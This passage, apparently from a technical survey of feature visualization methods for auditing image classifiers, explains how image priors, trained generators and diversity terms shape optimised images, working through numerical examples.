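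Suppose the program multiplies each wave's coefficient by $1/k$ when it builds the image, where $k$ is the number of cycles the wave makes across the image. The gradient for that coefficient is then also multiplied by $1/k$. With the plain update rule, the wave's amplitude in the image changes only $1/k^2$ as much as that of a one-cycle wave, given the same slope in the logit. A wave with 100 cycles therefore changes 10,000 times more slowly, so broad shapes can form before fine noise dominates.

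Colour values in photographs are also correlated, so where red is high, green and blue tend to be high too. Olah and colleagues measured these correlations in the training set and chose colour coordinates that vary independently. The resulting images looked better to them and developed faster.

Changing the coordinates, unlike adding a penalty, leaves every image's score the same, so a search with unlimited time could in principle still end in noise. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether the change only speeds up the search or also leads it to a different local maximum, though it did seem to reduce noise when they switched off the other remedies. A later, stricter version called MACO, used in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025), fixes the strength of every wave and lets the search change only the phase, which determines where the crests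 fall.

One can also restrict the search to images produced by a trained generator. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns that hand-designed constraints may introduce biases from outside the classifier.

### An example with two features

Suppose an image contains only two features, in amounts $a$ and $b$, and the logit is $3a + b$. The logit could increase forever if $a$ and $b$ had no limit, so let $a^2 + b^2 = 1$. More of one feature then means less of the other.

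The gradient is $(3, 1)$ everywhere. If the search starts with equal amounts, about $(0.71, 0.71)$, the logit is 2.83. A step of 0.1 times the gradient, followed by rescaling to stay within the budget, gives $(0.78, 0.63)$ and a logit of 2.97. The next step gives $(0.83, 0.56)$ and 3.05. The search approaches

$$(a, b) = \frac{(3, 1)}{\sqrt{3^2 + 1^2}} \approx (0.95,\ 0.32)$$

where the logit is $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.16. The amounts are in the same ratio as the weights, 3 to 1. But because each amount is multiplied by its weight again, the first feature supplies 90% of the logit and the second only 10%. The picture exaggerates the heaviest feature, in the sense that it contains three times as much of it as of the other, whatever the proportions in real photographs.

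Suppose the image can also contain a feature with amount $c$ and a weight of zero. Any amount of it uses up part of the budget without raising the logit, so the best image has $c = 0$. Without a budget, the gradient for $c$ is zero, and the image keeps whatever amount was in the starting noise. If the weight were negative, the search would push $c$ below zero. A concept that counts against the class therefore doesn't appear, and an auditor who wants to see it has to minimise the logit instead.

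A different limit gives a different picture, even though the classifier is the same. If the sizes of $a$ and $b$ have to add up to 1, the best image is $(1, 0)$, and the second feature disappears although the classifier uses it. If each can be anything up to 1, the best image is $(1, 1)$, which doesn't show that one weight is three times the other.

### Prototype Generation

Tagade and Rumbelow (2023), in *Prototype Generation*, combine some of these remedies in a method designed for auditing classifiers. They define a prototype as an input that maximises a class's logit while keeping the network's internal activations close to those for natural images. The procedure has six steps:

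1. Fill an image of 224 by 224 pixels with random colour values between 0 and 1.
2. Adjust the image until the network gives every class roughly the same chance. The loss for this stage is called the probability variance loss, $L_{pv}$.
3. Apply the preprocessing that the network expects. For ImageNet networks, this means subtracting the average colour of the training images and dividing by the standard deviation.
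4. Apply a random affine transformation. It rescales the image by a factor between 0.7 and 1.3, rotates it by up to 180 degrees in either direction, and shifts it by up to half its width and height.
5. Compute the loss $L_c + L_{hf}$. The class loss $L_c$ is the negative logit, and the high-frequency loss $L_{hf}$ penalises large differences between neighbouring pixels.
6. Update the pixels directly, using Adam with a learning rate of 0.05. Repeat steps 3 to 6 for a total of 512 steps.

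The balanced start prevents the search from starting with an image that already favours some class. Tagade and Rumbelow describe $L_{pv}$ in words but don't give a formula. Its name suggests that it is the variance of the class probabilities, which is zero when each of 1,000 classes has a probability of 0.1%. They also don't report a weight for $L_{hf}$, so someone repeating the work would have to choose one.

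A learning rate of 0.05 is quite large for pixels. Adam typically changes a pixel value by up to about the learning rate at each step, which here is a twentieth of the range from black to white. A pixel could in principle cross the whole range in 20 steps, so 512 steps leave plenty of time to replace the starting noise.

To choose the transformations, Tagade and Rumbelow tried 125 combinations of scaling, rotation and shift on one class, "goldfish", using ResNet-18. They kept the combination whose prototype produced activations most similar to the average for 100 goldfish photographs. The best combination, which rotated images by up to 180 degrees, scored 0.564 on their similarity measure. The fifth best differed only in rotating images by up to 30 degrees and scored 0.560, so there is little evidence that the larger rotations help. The tuning required photographs, but generating a prototype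 with the chosen settings does not.

Tagade and Rumbelow compare their method with Lucent, an open-source library that implements the approach of Olah and colleagues in PyTorch, a common framework for neural networks. Researchers still use Lucent. For example, *Probing the Probes* (2025) relied on its default transformations. Olah and colleagues' original settings, Lucent's defaults and Tagade and Rumbelow's method differ as follows.

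| | *Feature Visualization* | Lucent | Tagade and Rumbelow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | random noise | random noise | random noise, then balanced across classes |
| What the search adjusts | waves, with separated colours | waves, with separated colours | pixels |
| Penalty on neighbouring pixels | no | no | yes |
| Scaling | 0.95 to 1.05 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Rotation | up to 5 degrees | up to 10 degrees | up to 180 degrees |
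| Shift | up to 16 pixels, then up to 8 | up to 8 pixels, then up to 4 | up to half the image |
| Steps | 2,560 | 512 | 512 |

The focus on class logits, which Tagade and Rumbelow present as another difference, is mostly a difference in emphasis. Olah and colleagues also list the class logit as a possible objective, though they made most of their images for units inside the network.

Tagade and Rumbelow hold that optimising waves makes the images unrepresentative of the class, while Olah and colleagues found that it improved the images. Olah and colleagues judged the images by eye, whereas Tagade and Rumbelow also compared the network's activations with those for photographs, and found that prototypes came closer than Lucent's images. But their comparison changes the starting point, the coordinates, the penalty and the transformations all at once, so it supports the method as a whole without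 showing that optimising waves makes images less representative.

### What a maximum can and cannot show

If an arm appears in an optimised image of a dumbbell, it is most likely there because it raises the logit, at least in combination with the rest of the picture, so it is a good candidate for a test on photographs. Lucent's developers warn in its documentation that optimised images may pick up on spurious correlations instead of reflecting how a unit behaves on real images. This is partly an advantage for an auditor looking for spurious correlations.

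The picture doesn't show whether the arm is necessary or sufficient. Two of the dumbbell classifiers described earlier weight the dumbbell and the arm equally, one at 0.6 each and the other at 1.2 each. An arm is necessary for the first and sufficient for the second. If the amounts of dumbbell and arm can vary under the constraint $a^2 + b^2 = 1$, both classifiers have the same best image, about $(0.71, 0.71)$, because doubling the weights changes which photographs pass the threshold but not the direction in which the score rises fastest.

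Repeated parts are also easy to misread. Nguyen and colleagues describe images for "bell pepper" that show several scattered pieces of pepper instead of one whole pepper. When the search adjusts individual pixels, adding another piece is an easy way to raise the activation. A picture with six forearms would therefore not show that the network associates the class with six forearms, or that it ignores the shape of the whole object.

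A maximum also does not show how often a concept determines the outcome for natural images. Take the logit $3a + b$ again, and suppose the classifier assigns an image to the class when the logit is at least 2. In one collection of photographs, $a$ is always 0.6, while $b$ is 0.5 in half of them and 0 in the rest. The logits are 2.3 and 1.8, so the second feature determines whether each photograph is assigned to the class, although it supplies only 10% of the logit in the optimised image. In another collection, $a$ is either 0 or 1 and $b$ is never above 0.3, so the second feature never changes the outcome. The optimised image is the same for both collections because the search does not use the photographs.

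## Which images the search may find

Each remedy for noise biases the search towards some images over others. A smoothness penalty favours clean edges, and a trained generator can produce only the kinds of images it has learned to generate. Researchers call anything with this effect an image prior. An arm in an optimised image of a dumbbell may come from the classifier, the prior or both, so the choice of prior is an assumption of the audit.

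### The prior in the objective

A search with a prior maximises

$$f_c(x) + \alpha \log p(x)$$

where $p(x)$ is the plausibility of $x$ as an image, regardless of the classifier, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the prior.

The formula has a simple meaning if the search uses $\log P_c(x)$ instead of the logit and $\alpha$ is 1. The objective is then the logarithm of $p(x)P_c(x)$, which by Bayes' rule is proportional to the probability of the image given the class. The best image is the most probable picture of the class, according to the prior and the classifier combined. Nguyen and colleagues describe a version that also adds a little random noise at each step:

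$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon_1 \nabla \log P_c(x_t) + \epsilon_2 \nabla \log p(x_t) + \text{noise}$$

The noise keeps the search moving, so that it visits many plausible images of the class instead of climbing to a single maximum.

Most methods never compute $p(x)$, but they imply assumptions about it. Subtracting a penalty $R(x)$ from the logit amounts to assuming that $p(x)$ is proportional to $\exp(-R(x)/\alpha)$. In the earlier example, the row of alternating pixels had a total variation of 19.8 and the row with a single edge had 0.2. If $R$ is the total variation and $\alpha$ is 1, the row with the edge is $e^{19.6}$, or about 300 million, times as plausible as the alternating row. A hard constraint sets $p(x)$ to zero for every image that breaks it, so $\log p(x)$ is minus infinity and no logit is high enough to make up for it.

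Searching a dataset for the photographs with the highest logits is the extreme case of a strong prior, where $p(x)$ is $1/N$ for each of the $N$ photographs and zero for every other image. *Feature Visualization* places the methods on a spectrum between this and a search with no prior. A stronger prior produces images closer to those the classifier is used on, but is more likely to add misleading correlations.

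### Priors on pixels and waves

A search over raw pixels treats all images as equally plausible, so it excludes none. It also adds nothing from other data, but in practice the images it finds are so noisy that a person can't recognise what they might otherwise show.

Some early methods shrink every pixel value slightly towards the average at each step. Nguyen and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to a Gaussian prior, which penalises the squared distance from the average. This prior is badly suited to finding a hospital tag. On a scale from 0 to 1, shifting all 154,587 values in a CaffeNet image by 1/255 adds only about 2.4 to the sum of squares. A white tag of 20 by 50 pixels, whose values differ from the average by 0.5, adds 750. The prior therefore penalises the tag about 300 times as much as invisible noise.

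A smoothness penalty does discourage that noise, but a uniform grey image gets the lowest penalty. The penalty doesn't favour whole objects over fragments, which is one reason early images for "bell pepper" contain scattered pieces. According to Nguyen and colleagues, hand-designed priors of this kind only match the local statistics of photographs.

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, found that adjusting waves instead of pixels is not enough for newer networks. They used it to make images for all 1,000 ImageNet classes with a vision transformer, and the results contained far more fine detail than photographs do. They did not see this in older networks such as VGG. Their own method, MACO, writes each wave as $r e^{i\varphi}$, where $r$ is its strength and $\varphi$ its phase. It fixes every $r$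 at the average for ImageNet photographs and searches only over the phases:

$$\max_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_{T}\Big[f_c\big(T(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}))\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ adds up the waves to make an image, and $T$ is a random crop with some added noise. The justification comes from experiments in which people recognised objects mainly by phase.

Other networks recognise MACO's images fairly well. Fel and colleagues made images for a ResNet and showed them to six other classifiers, which identified 82 to 97% of them correctly, compared with 20 to 64% for images made by adjusting waves freely. They also asked 174 people to predict which of two partly covered versions of a photograph would excite a class unit more. People who had seen MACO's images did better than those who had seen the older kind. The older images did not help measurably more than seeing no images.

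The crops and the noise lower the logit. In a test on another transformer, the average logit was about 5 with the full method and nearly 12 without them. So these images are recognisable partly because the search does not raise the logit as far as it could.

MACO searches only images with an average natural spectrum, on the assumption that they can show every feature that matters. An image of regular stripes concentrates its energy in a few waves, so MACO can't produce one, even if stripes are what the classifier responds to most. It also can't leave a background blank, because every wave must have its full strength somewhere, so the search adds texture whether or not the classifier responds to it. Fel and colleagues partly deal with this by recording the gradients during the search and fading out the areas where they were small. They also acknowledge that an image may have to depart from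 the natural spectrum to reveal a spurious feature, which is what an auditor is looking for.

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) reports a related difficulty when the search starts from a photograph. Fixing the wave strengths at the photograph's own values gave noisier results with less contrast than adjusting the waves freely. The paper attributes this to MACO being too restrictive for this use. A natural spectrum also doesn't guarantee natural activations inside the network, and path similarity directly measures how natural those activations are.

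### Matching the activations of photographs

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, drop the class logit from the objective. They take 50 photographs of the class, record the network's activations at several layers, and search for an image whose activations have the same distribution. For each channel, which is the set of values that one filter produces across the image, they sort the values from lowest to highest. They do the same for the photographs, average the sorted lists, and minimise

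$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(z_{(i)} - \bar z'_{(i)}\big)^2$$

where $z_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest value for the synthetic image and $\bar z'_{(i)}$ the average of the $i$-th smallest values for the photographs.

This loss discourages repetition. Suppose a channel responds to peppers and has four positions, and the sorted values for photographs average 0, 0, 1 and 5. An image with one pepper might produce exactly these values and have a loss of zero. An image with three peppers might produce 0, 5, 5 and 5, which gives a loss of $(0 + 25 + 16 + 0)/4$, or 10.25. The image with three peppers would score higher in a search that maximised the activation.

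VITAL's images are easier to recognise than MACO's. CLIP, a separate network that matches images to text, identified the class of 67% of the images VITAL made for a ResNet-50, compared with 69% of real photographs and 13% of MACO's images. The ResNet-50 itself recognised only 29% of MACO's images. Fel and colleagues report a far higher figure using different networks and image sizes, so MACO's results seem to depend heavily on the settings.

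Recognisable images have a drawback for an auditor, however, because much of their content comes from the photographs. If all 50 photographs show an arm holding the dumbbell, the channels that respond to arms will be active, and the search will produce an arm even if the classifier gives those channels no weight for "dumbbell". VITAL's images therefore show what the network encodes about typical photographs of the class, which may be more than it relies on. They are also unlikely to show a hospital tag that none of the 50 photographs has, so the method loses the main advantage of constructing images.

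When Görgün and colleagues added 20 pictures of other classes to the reference set, the share of optimised images that CLIP recognised fell from 67% to 47%, which suggests that the images follow the reference photographs closely. But the ResNet-50 still assigned 99.9% of the images to the intended class. A high score from the classifier therefore doesn't show that everything in the picture came from it.

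They also tried weighting each activation by its estimated relevance to the class. For "agaric", a kind of mushroom, this left little more than the cap in the image. The weighted version is better suited to an audit, but it depends on the method for estimating relevance and still starts from what the photographs contain.

### Trained generators

A generator is a network that turns a short list of numbers, called a code, into an image. Nguyen and colleagues describe a method of 2016 that searches over codes instead of pixels:

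$$h^* = \arg\max_h \big(f_c(G(h)) - R(h)\big)$$

Here $G$ is the generator, $h$ is a code of 4,096 numbers, and $R$ is a small penalty that keeps the code within the usual range. Backpropagation runs through the classifier and then through the generator to the code. Changing one number in the code changes many pixels at once, so the search tends to produce whole objects instead of scattered fragments.

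The method assumes that the generator can produce whatever the classifier responds to. The generator makes each image from 4,096 numbers, while the pixels have 154,587 values, so it can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible images. Its training also favours CaffeNet, the network that the researchers then examined, because the generator learned to reconstruct ImageNet pictures from the activations in a late layer of that network. Any detail that CaffeNet discards before that layer is missing from those activations, so the generator has to fill it in using patterns learned in training.

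Nguyen and colleagues warn that a powerful prior can mislead, because it is unclear whether a feature comes from the prior or the classifier. They found their own generator less restrictive than they expected, as it could also draw blurred and cut-up pictures. In the test with swapped colour channels, the generator reproduced the wrong colours although it was trained on normal ones. This is good evidence that the generator doesn't impose natural colours, but little evidence of whether it adds arms to dumbbells.

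*DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) uses Stable Diffusion, a much larger generator that draws pictures from a text description. Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes it in a series of steps, guided by a numerical encoding of the text. If no further randomness enters, the final image depends only on the starting noise and the encoding, so one can backpropagate from the classifier through all the steps and adjust both. The search starts with the prompt "a photograph of a" followed by the class name.

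A text prompt alone is too imprecise for some purposes. Augustin and colleagues studied several units that all respond to some kind of water. Images generated from the prompt "water" activated two of them only weakly. After optimisation, the images activated them more strongly than any training photograph did, and each unit responded most strongly to a different type of water.

But the generator's faults also end up in the picture. Stable Diffusion often draws malformed hands, so a strange hand on a dumbbell wouldn't be evidence about the classifier. Augustin and colleagues tried to change a photograph to show a clumber, a breed of spaniel. Stable Diffusion didn't connect the word with dogs and drew a person, and the optimisation failed to turn the person into a dog. Someone who saw only the result might suspect that the classifier associates clumbers with people. Augustin and colleagues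 also note that if Stable Diffusion can't generate a concept at all, the search may miss a weakness that involves it.

Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2026), in *ProDG*, apply a newer generator, FLUX, to individual channels instead of classes. They optimise the encoding of the text prompt, as another method called DiffExplainer also does. For each channel they start from the class name whose pictures excite it most purely, and penalise the search for moving far from that name. Purity is the channel's share of the activity at the place where it is most active:

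$$\frac{Z_{c,h,w}}{\lVert Z_{:,h,w} \rVert}$$

The numerator is the activation of channel $c$ at position $(h,w)$, and the denominator is the length of the vector of all channels' activations there. Borycki and colleagues call the results prototypes, but these are not images that maximise a class logit.

Before computing purity, the method rotates the activations with a matrix $U$, so that each new channel is a mixture of old ones. It also rotates the last layer's weights to cancel this out, so the classifier's predictions do not change. Borycki and colleagues say that this guarantees faithfulness to the classifier, but the guarantee covers only the predictions, not the pictures. They choose $U$ to maximise the purity of FLUX-generated images. If FLUX usually generates arms and dumbbells together, the search may settle on a channel that combines them, so the generator influences both which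 concepts the method looks for and how they appear in the images.

The method needs no photographs from the auditor, which is useful for a hospital that can't share its X-rays. But FLUX was trained on images the auditor has no control over, and they may not include a particular hospital's tag. Borycki and colleagues admit that the method may fail for concepts outside FLUX's training data, and recommend a specialised generator for specialised subjects.

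### How often a generator draws a concept anyway

Suppose a generator draws an arm in 90% of its pictures of dumbbells. If arms don't affect the classifier's score and aren't correlated with anything that does, guiding the generator with the classifier leaves the share at 90%. An auditor who finds arms in nine of ten optimised images therefore can't conclude that the classifier relies on arms.

A classifier that favours arms changes the odds, which are the probability of an arm divided by the probability of no arm. If an arm adds $\delta$ to the logit, and the search draws images in proportion to $p(x)\exp(f_c(x)/\alpha)$, the odds after guidance are

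$$\frac{q}{1-q} = e^{\delta/\alpha} \cdot \frac{b}{1-b}$$

where $b$ is the share of pictures with an arm before guidance and $q$ the share after it. If the classifier triples the odds, they rise from 9 to 27, and the share rises from 90% to $27/28$, or about 96%. If the generator draws arms in only 1% of its pictures, the odds rise from $1/99$ to $3/99$ and the share to about 3%.

| Share before guidance | Classifier ignores arms | Classifier triples the odds | Classifier cuts the odds to a third |
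|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 96% | 75% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 25% |
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 0.3% |

With the classifier that triples the odds, arms appear in nearly every picture from one generator and hardly any from another. In the first row, arms appear in three quarters of the pictures even if they count against the class.

Giving the classifier more weight reduces the generator's influence. Dividing $\alpha$ by 10 raises the factor from 3 to $3^{10}$, or about 59,000, and the share in the last row from 1% to 99.8%. But the search then also accepts less plausible images, and noise may reappear. If the generator never produces an arm, the share of images with one stays at zero whatever the factor.

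A search for the single best image is affected too. Suppose it has to choose between two images that differ only in the arm. It picks the one with the arm if

$$\delta > -\alpha \log\frac{p(\text{with arm})}{p(\text{without arm})}$$

If the image with the arm is nine times as plausible, the search includes the arm unless doing so lowers the logit by more than $2.2\alpha$. If the image without the arm is 99 times as plausible, the arm has to raise the logit by more than $4.6\alpha$ to appear.

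Real searches don't follow these formulas exactly. Augustin and colleagues take only 20 optimisation steps when they edit a photograph, so the result may depend heavily on where the search started.

### Controls for the prior

Fel and colleagues write that using a generator makes it impossible to separate the classifier's contribution from the prior's. This is true of a single image, but less true of many images with a suitable comparison.

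The simplest comparison is with pictures that the generator draws without the classifier. Dividing the odds with guidance by the odds without it gives the factor by which the classifier changed them:

$$\frac{q/(1-q)}{b/(1-b)}$$

The auditor should use the same prompt and starting noise for the optimised and unguided pictures. If the prompt for the unguided pictures didn't mention dumbbells, any arms that the generator draws with dumbbells would seem to come from the classifier. Augustin and colleagues show the unguided picture next to the optimised one, but leave readers to compare them by eye. With separate random samples, an auditor would need about 240 pictures in each set to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 90% to 96%, and about 800 for a rise from 1% to 3%. Using the same starting noise should reduce these numbers, because the auditor can compare the pictures in pairs and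 count how often an arm appeared or disappeared.

This comparison can still go wrong when the classifier responds to something that the generator often draws together with arms. Suppose half of the unguided pictures show a gym, and the generator draws arms in 98% of gym scenes and 50% of the others, so arms appear in 74% of the pictures overall. Guiding the search with a classifier that responds to gyms but not to arms might raise the share of gym scenes to 90%. Arms would then appear in 93% of the pictures, and their odds would be almost five times as high as before. The auditor would have to compare gym scenes only with other gym scenes, or edit the arm out of a picture and see whether the logit changes.

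Comparing two classifiers with the same generator removes the need to know how often it draws arms. If one triples the odds and the other leaves them unchanged, the first has three times the odds of the second, whether the unguided share is 90% or 1%. Augustin and colleagues build such a comparison into the search by maximising

$$P_c^{(1)}(x) - P_c^{(2)}(x)$$

which is the difference between the probabilities that two classifiers give to the class. For "steel arch bridge", they compared a CLIP model, which classifies images by how well they match the class name, with a network trained on ImageNet. The search produced stone bridges that only CLIP called steel arch bridges. CLIP made the same mistake on real photographs of stone bridges, and it mislabelled 14% of ImageNet's validation images of viaducts in this way. So the finding did not depend on Stable Diffusion.

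This comparison misses anything the two classifiers share, because it cancels out. If both learned from ImageNet and both triple the odds of an arm, the ratio is 1, so the search for disagreement does not favour images with arms. Ideally, the second classifier would be known to ignore arms, but an auditor seldom has such a classifier.

Repeating the search with a second prior helps to reveal biases in the first. Suppose a second generator draws arms in 20% of its pictures of dumbbells. A classifier that triples the odds of arms would raise this to 43%, compared with 96% for the first generator, though the factor is 3 in both cases. If the factor is large with one generator and close to 1 with the other, a link such as the one between gyms and arms is a likely explanation.

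Two generators trained on photographs from the web may share biases, so it is better to choose a second prior of a different kind, such as MACO. If the arm also appears with MACO, it cannot have come from a generator. If it doesn't, the result is harder to interpret, because MACO may have failed to produce a recognisable arm.

### Adversarially trained classifiers

Fel and colleagues note that unconstrained searches produce less noise with adversarially trained classifiers, which learn from photographs altered to cause mistakes. A linear classifier shows why. Suppose that in photographs of the class, pixel value $i$ lies on average $m_i$ above the midpoint between that class and the others. Giving it a weight $w_i$ of the same sign adds $w_i m_i$ to the average score. If an adversary may change every value by up to $\epsilon$, it can take away $\epsilon |w_i|$, which leaves

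$$|w_i|\,\big(|m_i| - \epsilon\big)$$

Ordinary training can use any pixel value for which $m_i$ isn't zero, however small the difference. Under adversarial training, a weight helps only if the difference is larger than $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon$ at four steps out of 255, relying on a difference of half a step makes the classifier worse, while an arm that brightens part of the picture by 50 steps remains useful. The classifier therefore loses the many tiny weights that let noise add up to a high score. A search then has to make changes that a person can see, so $f_c$ in effect imposes part of the constraint that would otherwise have to come from the prior.

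This makes such classifiers convenient to study, but their training has changed what they rely on. Augustin and colleagues searched for images that an adversarially trained transformer would recognise but an ordinary one of the same design would not. The resulting images kept the shapes of the objects but had smooth, cartoon-like surfaces with little texture, and the ordinary network gave them a confidence of zero. An ordinary classifier might recognise a dumbbell by the fine pattern on its metal handle, while an adversarially trained one can't make much use of that pattern and may depend more on the arm.

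Some findings from one network also apply to others. The spurious concepts in *Spuriosity Rankings* came from a single adversarially trained network, and the 89 networks in that study were on average less accurate on photographs without those concepts. But an average over many classes doesn't show that a particular network relies on a particular concept, so an auditor still has to test the original classifier.

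An adversarially trained classifier can also influence a search when a different classifier is under study. According to Augustin and colleagues, earlier methods for editing ImageNet photographs to change a classifier's decision needed an adversarially trained helper to keep the edits recognisable. If the helper relies on arms, it may add an arm to the image. The helper then acts as part of the prior, so the auditor should keep using it when generating the comparison images without the classifier under study.

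## Making a diverse set of images

Even with a well-chosen prior, a search that ends in a single image can hide a concept that the classifier relies on. Suppose an image contains a dumbbell in amount $a$ and an arm in amount $b$, and the logit for "dumbbell" is

$$f(a, b) = \max(a, b)$$

Either a dumbbell or an arm is then enough for a high score. Under the earlier limit, $a^2 + b^2 = 1$, the two best images are $(1, 0)$, which shows only a dumbbell, and $(0, 1)$, which shows only an arm. Each has a logit of 1, while an equal mixture reaches only 0.71. If the starting image contains slightly more dumbbell than arm, the gradient is $(1, 0)$, so every step adds to the dumbbell and the limit reduces the arm towards zero. The auditor sees a clear dumbbell but no evidence that an arm alone would score as highly. With the earlier logit, $3a + b$, the image also showed the second feature, in a smaller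 amount.

A network can easily compute a maximum, because $\max(a, b) = b + \max(a - b, 0)$, and the last term is a unit that replaces a negative sum with zero. Many classes need something like a maximum. The logit for "grocery store" has to be high both for rows of fruit and for a shopfront seen from the car park, which have little in common. Researchers use the term "facets" for visually distinct kinds of input that excite the same unit or class.

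An auditor could repeat the search from other random noise, but this may add little variety because different noise images activate the network's features by nearly the same amounts. Suppose noise contains on average 0.10 of the dumbbell feature and 0.05 of the arm feature, and each varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.01. The arm feature would then start out stronger than the dumbbell feature in only about one run in 5,000. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues report that searches from different random images often converge to similar results. Starting from very different pictures doesn't always help either. For one hidden unit, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, started one search from a white photocopier and another from a truck, and both produced a yellow dog.

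### Facets taken from photographs

If the auditor has photographs of the class, they can steer the search towards different facets. Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN*, sorted photographs of a class into clusters by their activations in the layer before the logits. They called the clusters styles. Some differed in the scale or angle of the object, others in its colour or in what else the picture showed. To make an image for one style, they changed the gradient. In their network it has the form

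$$\nabla_x f_c = w_c\, m_7 W_7\, m_6 W_6\, m_5\, \frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial x}$$

where $\Phi$ is the output of the convolutional layers, $W_6$, $W_7$ and $w_c$ are the weights of the layers after them, and each $m$ is a mask with a 1 for every active unit and a 0 for every inactive one. Normally the current image determines the masks. Wei and colleagues replaced $m_7$ with the mask of a cluster, so that the search could use only the units that are active for that style. *Feature Visualization* describes this as optimising for the centre of each cluster, but the cluster only decides which units stay on.

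They also tried random masks that switched off half the units in two layers. Different masks produced different styles, while changing the starting noise made less difference. This version needs no photographs, but masking changes the classifier, so an auditor would have to check that the finished images also score high in the complete network.

The 2016 method of Nguyen and colleagues leaves the network alone and changes the starting image:

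1. Take the roughly 1,300 training photographs of a class and record the 4,096 activations in the layer before the logits for each.
2. Compress each list to 50 numbers and then to two, so that every photograph becomes a point on a map where similar photographs are close together.
3. Divide the points into ten clusters.
4. For each cluster, average the 15 photographs nearest its centre, pixel by pixel. The average is a blurry picture with the typical colours and layout of the cluster.
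5. Start an ordinary search from each average.

For "bell pepper", the ten images included a single red pepper on a white background, a group of red peppers, yellow peppers, and green peppers on the plant. For "bow tie", one facet showed bow ties on cats. When the search for "fishing reel" started from a photograph of a fish on grass, it added more fish instead of reels. This suggests that fish raise the "fishing reel" logit. Testing the classifier on photographs of fish without any tackle would show whether fish alone are sufficient.

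The starting image only influences where the search begins. *The Mind's Eye* (2021) uses the cluster to guide the whole search. For each cluster, it combines the activations of the ten images closest to the centre into a target, giving closer images more weight, and then searches for an image whose activations match that target.

As in other audits that start from a dataset, the clusters can't include a facet that no photograph shows. Looking for facets outside the dataset requires another way to make the search produce different images.

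### A reward for being different

*Feature Visualization* optimises several images at once and adds a diversity term, which rewards them for differing from one another. To compare two images, Olah and colleagues first compute a Gram matrix $G$ for each, a table that records which channels of a layer are active in the same places:

$$G_{i,j} = \sum_{x,y} h_{x,y,i}\, h_{x,y,j}$$

Here $h_{x,y,i}$ is the activation of channel $i$ at position $(x, y)$. They then write each table as one long vector and add up the cosine similarities of all pairs of images, with a minus sign:

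$$C_{\text{diversity}} = -\sum_a \sum_{b \neq a} \frac{\mathrm{vec}(G_a) \cdot \mathrm{vec}(G_b)}{\lVert \mathrm{vec}(G_a)\rVert\, \lVert \mathrm{vec}(G_b)\rVert}$$

The search maximises this together with the activation.

Suppose one channel responds to arms and another to dumbbells, with activations of 0 or 1. Two images with the same arm, one on the left and one on the right, have the same Gram matrix because it sums over all positions. Their similarity is 1, so moving the arm earns no reward. An image with only an arm and an image with only a dumbbell have a similarity of 0. The matrix also shows whether the two channels are active in the same place. If they overlap in one image but not in another, the flattened Gram matrices are $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ and $(1, 0, 0, 1)$, and the similarity is 0.71.

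Olah and colleagues mostly applied the diversity term to units inside the network. A single optimised image for one unit showed eyes and downward curves, so the unit seemed to detect the tops of dogs' heads. With the term added, some images had no eyes and one had upward curves, which suggested that the unit responds mainly to fur. Photographs supported this, and one that strongly activated the unit showed a spoon coloured and textured like dog fur. An auditor who had seen only the first image would have tested whether the unit responds to the tops of dogs' heads, rather than to fur.

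### Why the minimum distance matters

Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, also optimise a batch, but reward only the distance between its two most similar images. They maximise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} y(x_i) + \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i) + \lambda \min_{i \neq j} d(x_i, x_j)$$

The first term is the activation of the chosen unit, summed over the $n$ images, and the second is the image prior. In the third term, $d$ is the straight-line distance between the activations of two images in the preceding convolutional layer, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to this distance.

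The motivation comes from cells in the visual cortex that respond to stripes of a certain width and direction, regardless of where the light and dark stripes fall. The position of the stripes, called the phase, runs around a circle because shifting the pattern by one full period gives the same picture. Ideally, the phases in a batch of six images would be spaced evenly around the circle, 60° apart.

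By contrast, a poor batch has three images at one phase and three at the opposite phase. From any given image, the other five are 0°, 0°, 180°, 180° and 180° away, which averages 108°. In the even batch, they are 60°, 60°, 120°, 120° and 180° away, which also averages 108°. The mean angle is therefore the same for six different images as for two images repeated three times, whereas the minimum angle is 60° for the even batch and 0° for the poor one.

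Cadena and colleagues go further and claim that with more than four images, the two clusters have a larger average L2 (straight-line) distance than the even batch. This is wrong for six images. On a circle of radius 1, the average is 1.49 for the even batch and 1.20 for the clusters. The average squared distance is 2.4 for both.

But their worry is justified for properties that vary along a line, such as how much of a forearm is visible. If the values run from 0 to 1, six evenly spaced images have an average pairwise distance of 0.47, while three images at each end have an average of 0.60. Maximising the average would therefore produce copies of the two extremes. Maximising the minimum distance would favour the evenly spaced images, whose minimum is 0.2 rather than 0.

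The Gram-matrix term has the same weakness because it adds up the cosines of all the pairs. If activations can't be negative, the angle between two Gram vectors is at most 90°. Six images spread evenly from one extreme to the other, 18° apart, have cosines that add up to 10.4 over the 15 pairs. Putting three images at each extreme lowers the total to 6, so this arrangement scores better than the even spread.

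### How much variety a unit tolerates

If $\lambda$ is too large, the images differ from one another but no longer excite the unit. Cadena and colleagues tried eleven values from 0.02 to 20.48, each double the one before. For every unit, they kept the largest value at which the average activation stayed above 90% of its maximum. They chose the 90% threshold by looking at the images.

The first test of the method used a simulated cell that responds to all phases but slightly prefers one. Without the diversity term, four of six images showed the preferred phase. With a suitable $\lambda$ and a threshold of 80%, the phases of the six images were spread evenly around the circle.

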